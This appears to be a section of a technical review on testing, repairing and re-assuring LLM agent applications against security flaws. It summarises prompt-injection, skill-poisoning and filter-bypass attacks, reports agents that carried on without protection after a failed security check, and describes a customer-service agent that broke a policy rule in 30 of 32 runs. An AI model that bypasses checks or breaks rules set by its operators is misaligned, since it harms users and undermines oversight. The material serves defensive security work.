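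LLMSmith and AgentFuzz couldn't have found this flaw because OpenClaw is written in TypeScript. A fuzzer that supported TypeScript but sent only user requests might also have missed it. Of the 24 flaws that TrustProbe found in OpenClaw, only one still worked when the researchers sent the skill's text as a request.

Approval rules can help, but the main test used permissive settings. Eight of the 11 agents have configurable approval rules, and those eight accounted for 89 of the 104 flaws. Under the strictest settings that still let the agents run unattended, 31 of the 89 remained exploitable, either because the program acted without checking the rules or because the rules didn't cover the action. The researchers saw explicit refusals in only some of the other 58 cases, so some of those attacks may have failed for unrelated reasons.

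### Which methods have evidence for which flaws

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Shown" means a published study used the method to find or stop at least one flaw or attack of that type. A method marked "shown" may still be unreliable. TaintP2X, for example, missed three of seven query flaws. "Argued" means there is a good reason to expect the method to help but no direct test, and "unknown" means there is neither.

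Threat modeling has few "shown" entries because studies usually score whole lists of threats without separating these types of flaw. The "argued" entry for faulty parsing under policy monitors applies only to a monitor in the operating system, not to one that checks tool calls.

| Type of flaw | Threat modeling | Architecture review | Static analysis | Fuzzing | Policy monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
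| Running code or commands from a model | Argued | Argued | Shown (TaintP2X, LLMSmith) | Shown (AgentFuzz) | Shown (AgentSpec) |
| Running queries from a model | Argued | Argued | Shown (TaintP2X) | Shown (AgentFuzz) | Shown (SQLite's authorizer) |
| Reading or writing the wrong files | Argued | Argued | Shown (TaintP2X) | Shown (TrustProbe) | Shown (Tether) |
| Tool calls that serve an attacker | Shown (AP2 study) | Shown (CaMeL, FIDES) | Shown (AgentFlow) | Shown (VeriGrey) | Shown (Progent, FORGE) |
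| Harmful instructions in an installed skill | Unknown | Unknown | Shown (LLMSmith) | Shown (TrustProbe) | Shown (approval rules) |
| Leaks through displayed replies | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Faulty parsing of replies | Unknown | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| False content in a permitted message | Argued | Argued | Unknown | Argued | Unknown |

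## Confirming a fix and checking again after changes

ChuanhuChatGPT, a chatbot program, had a flaw that let HTML written by a model run malicious code in a user's browser (CVE-2024-3402). Ma and colleagues had an AI agent write a patch, which blocked three versions of the attack. Another version still worked because some messages took a route through the program that skipped the new code. Anyone who tested only one of the blocked versions would have concluded that the flaw was fixed. The developers' own fix cleans every message just before the program displays it, so it covers all the routes.

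### Testing the code with fixed replies

Ma and colleagues prepared tests for all 116 flaws in LiLCVE, including the 41 that need the model to take part:

1. The *baseline test* repeats a known demonstration of the attack.
2. *Variants* exploit the same underlying mistake in other ways. The researchers kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version of the program and failed on the fixed version.
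3. *Functional tests* check that legitimate uses still work. The researchers kept a test only if both versions passed it.
4. If an attack depends on what a model writes, the test replays a fixed malicious reply instead of calling the model.

Fixed model replies keep chance out of the result. A live model might happen to refuse during an attack, and a useless patch would then pass. A patch succeeds only if the program builds, every attack fails and every functional test passes. There are 429 security tests and 411 functional tests, or between three and four of each per flaw on average.

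The researchers assume that the official fix is correct, so they discard any variant that gets past it. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs a correct fix to compare patches with. A reviewer checking a new fix should keep such variants, because they show that the fix is incomplete.

#### What replay leaves untested

Replaying fixed replies tests only the code that handles them, not whether an attacker could get a model to write them. Ma and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. A reviewer can deal with it by assuming the attacker will succeed. The fixed replies also can't cover everything a model might write.

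A fixed reply also cannot show what a live model does after the program blocks it, so testers need some live runs too. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes agents that continued without protection after a security check failed. In 68 runs, they did so even though a signature-verification tool had correctly returned a negative result.

Replay can't test a fix that acts before the model replies, such as a new instruction in the prompt or a detector that scans incoming email. Testers have to attack the live program, and repeating the original attack isn't enough. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a test of seven models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent. Part of the increase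 may come from the extra attempts, but real attackers can also try more than once.

### How well AI agents repaired the flaws

Ma and colleagues used these tests to compare five repair tools, each with four models. On average, the 20 pairings fixed 25.8 percent of the flaws that involve the model and 36.6 percent of the LLM-ecosystem flaws.

The researchers also report a 15.5-point gap compared with conventional vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence. It matches the average of seven published scores, six of them from SWE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary software issues.

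It is also unclear how much of the 10.8-point gap comes from the model's involvement. The odds of a successful repair were about 42 percent lower for flaws that involve the model. That difference stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for one other factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, but shrank to about 22 percent when they adjusted for all the factors together. They give no margin of error for the 22 percent figure. The size of the fix may explain part of the difference, since the official fixes changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that involve the model and 14 for the others.

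Sixteen of the 20 pairings fixed nothing in at least one of three categories: generated queries, agent or tool actions, and displayed output. These categories contain only seven, seven and four flaws, respectively, so a tool that could fix a quarter of all display flaws would still have about a 32 percent chance of failing on all four. The combined results are more informative, with the pairings fixing display flaws in 5 of 64 attempts, compared with 135 of 400 for flaws in which the program runs generated code.

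In Ma and colleagues' counts, 339 of the 469 failed patches (72.3 percent) also passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. They describe the 72.3 percent as a share of all generated patches, but with the 201 successful patches included, the share is about half.

Of those 339 patches, 120 stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate use, and 219 kept the program working but left an attack open. A developer who checked only that the program still worked would have accepted all 420 patches that passed the functional tests, even though more than half of them were still vulnerable.

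### What developers' own fixes achieved

Human developers' fixes often fail too. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* covers 221 vulnerabilities, including ordinary web flaws, in 50 applications. Developers tried to fix 159 of them. Afterward, attackers could no longer exploit 104, and another 12 were blocked only if users configured the program correctly. The other 43 remained exploitable.

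The developers used six kinds of measure, sometimes several for one flaw.

| Measure | Flaws | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out unsafe content | 93 | Filters can miss attacks that nobody anticipated |
| Replacing the code with a safer version | 34 | Developers have to rewrite the feature |
| Warning users | 25 | The flaw stays in the program |
| Removing the feature | 13 | Users lose it |
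| Moving the code to an experimental package | 12 | The flaw stays, and users take on the risk |
| Isolating the code, for example in a container | 2 | It uses more resources and doesn't suit tasks that make lasting changes |

The study doesn't give a success rate for each measure, but its counts allow rough estimates. Incomplete filters accounted for 24 of the 43 failures, so filtering failed about a quarter of the time. Another 17 failures involved only a warning or a move to an experimental package. Developers used those two measures for at most 37 flaws, so at least about 46 percent of those flaws remained exploitable.

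PALChain, a LangChain component, shows how a filter can keep failing. It answered reasoning and arithmetic questions by running model-written Python code. After researchers reported that it could run malicious commands (CVE-2023-36258), the developers blocked certain functions. Researchers got around the filter, the developers extended it, and researchers got around it again. Testers who treated the first fix as correct would have discarded the variants that defeated it.

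The developers eventually acknowledged that blocking known dangers couldn't guarantee safety, and moved PALChain to an experimental package. Allowing only a short list of safe operations would have been more secure but would have limited what PALChain could do. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, faces the same trade-off because it has to run its programs to test them, and some of those programs may legitimately need to delete files.

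The evidence for this trade-off comes mostly from developers' comments, because the study didn't measure how much functionality each fix removed. The study recommends splitting general tools into narrower ones, such as separate tools for fetching, processing and charting data. A reviewer could then set different permissions for each.

### Which evidence lapses after a change

A fix also creates a new version of the program, and some of the evidence about the old version may no longer apply. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines a deployment as a model and its settings, a prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and an environment. Changing any of these may change what the agent does, so Huang treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment.

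Repeating the whole review after every prompt edit would be impractical. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on. After a change, a reviewer can reuse evidence only if everything it depends on is known to be unchanged. For example, a new model may invalidate a code review done with AI, but not a verified record of how the program was built. Koch hasn't tested the proposal in production.

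Applied to the office assistant, this approach gives roughly the following results.

| What changes | What to check again | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Attack rates, including those measured with a detector running | Proofs about the parser, replay tests and database permissions |
| Prompt | Attack rates, and any finding that the model ignores a particular input | The same |
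| Tool list | The threat model, capability inventory, paths to dangerous functions and attack rates | Proofs and replay tests for unchanged code |
| Permissions | Every claim that relies on the old permissions | Proofs about the parser |
| Policy | Proofs about the old rules, tests of what the monitor refuses and attack rates | Proofs about the parser, and database permissions |

A proof about the tool-call parser still holds after a model update if the company keeps using the same parser, because the proof doesn't depend on which model writes the reply. Switching models can mean switching parsers, though. The vLLM flaw, for example, was in a parser for one model, Qwen3-Coder. The reviewer should also check that the program still enforces any limit on reply length that the proof assumes.

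An attack success rate measured on one model doesn't carry over to another, because it depends on how that model responds. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A newer model isn't always safer. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on an attack that relies on the wording of a tool's description. The attack's success rate fell from 75 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 72 percent with GPT-4o to 78 percent with GPT-5.4.

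An agent's security still depends on the model it uses after a defense is added. In tests described in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 5 percent of attacks got past the defense PromptArmor when the agent used a Llama model, and 12.5 percent when it used GPT-4o mini.

The company may not know that the model has changed. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, warn that a provider can replace a model without changing its name. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, similarly note that companies relying on outside models can't freeze the configuration they tested. The company should therefore record the date as well as the model name with each attack rate, and repeat the live tests from time to time even if nobody has changed the assistant.

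An auditor can also check whether a company would notice that its evidence no longer applies. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) suggests deliberately changing something, such as a prompt or a tool's permissions, to see whether the system identifies the affected claims.

Little research examines how long such evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers and found only 14 that dealt mainly with the validity of evidence over time. It also notes that the field has no established way to decide when a change to a tool invalidates earlier results. The table for the office assistant is therefore inferred from what each kind of evidence depends on, and nobody has tested it.

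### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case makes these dependencies explicit. It includes the claim, evidence and assumptions, along with an argument, which Lee and colleagues describe as the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Huang applies this approach to 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent for a phone company. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a suspended line after a record shows that the line's contract has ended. Such a record came up in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

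Huang then considers a version with a *gate*, a simple policy monitor that refuses the forbidden call. The assurance case for that version looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent never restores a line after a record in the same run has shown that its contract has ended |
| Version | The agent running on claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, with the benchmark's default policy and the gate |
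| Argument | The gate checks every restoration call and refuses it if such a record has appeared |
| Evidence | The gate's rule, and a replay in which it refused all 30 forbidden calls |
| Assumptions | No restoration call bypasses the gate, the record stays available to it, and nothing changes between the check and the action |
| Gap | Whether the contract has really ended |

Under these assumptions, the claim holds for every run with the gate but is still false for the version without it. The argument doesn't depend on the model, so it should still work after a model update if the assumptions hold. A new tool that restores lines by another route would break the argument, and a new record format that the gate doesn't recognize might break it too.

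The fix also leaves other claims without evidence. Without the gate, the agent had followed seven of Huang's 20 rules in every recorded run where they applied. But the replay stopped when the gate refused a call, so nobody knows whether the agent would still follow those rules after a refusal. Huang therefore doesn't apply the earlier results to the new version.

Good scores on outcomes can't fill this gap in the evidence. Let *V* mean that a run breaks a rule, *F* that it fails the outcome check, and *B* that it breaks the rule but passes the outcome check. Then

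Pr(*V*) ≤ Pr(*F*) + Pr(*B*)

A low failure rate limits only the first term, so someone also has to measure the second. For the rule about ended contracts, *B* occurred in 22 of the 456 runs, or 4.8 percent.

Combining several claims weakens the conclusion. Suppose testers have shown that an agent breaks each of five rules in at most 1 percent of runs, with 95 percent confidence for each rule. They can then conclude only that the agent breaks one or more of the rules in at most 5 percent of runs, with at least 75 percent confidence, because any of the five estimates could be wrong.

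The gap in the table would remain even if every test passed, because the gate relies on the company's record, which may be out of date. Huang lists "never restore a line whose contract has actually ended" as a separate claim and finds that none of the methods can check it, because the agent, the gate and the log all lack access to the contract's true state. The office assistant has a similar gap. Its monitor can ensure that messages go only to addresses on the contact list, but it can't detect whether a supplier's address now belongs to someone else.
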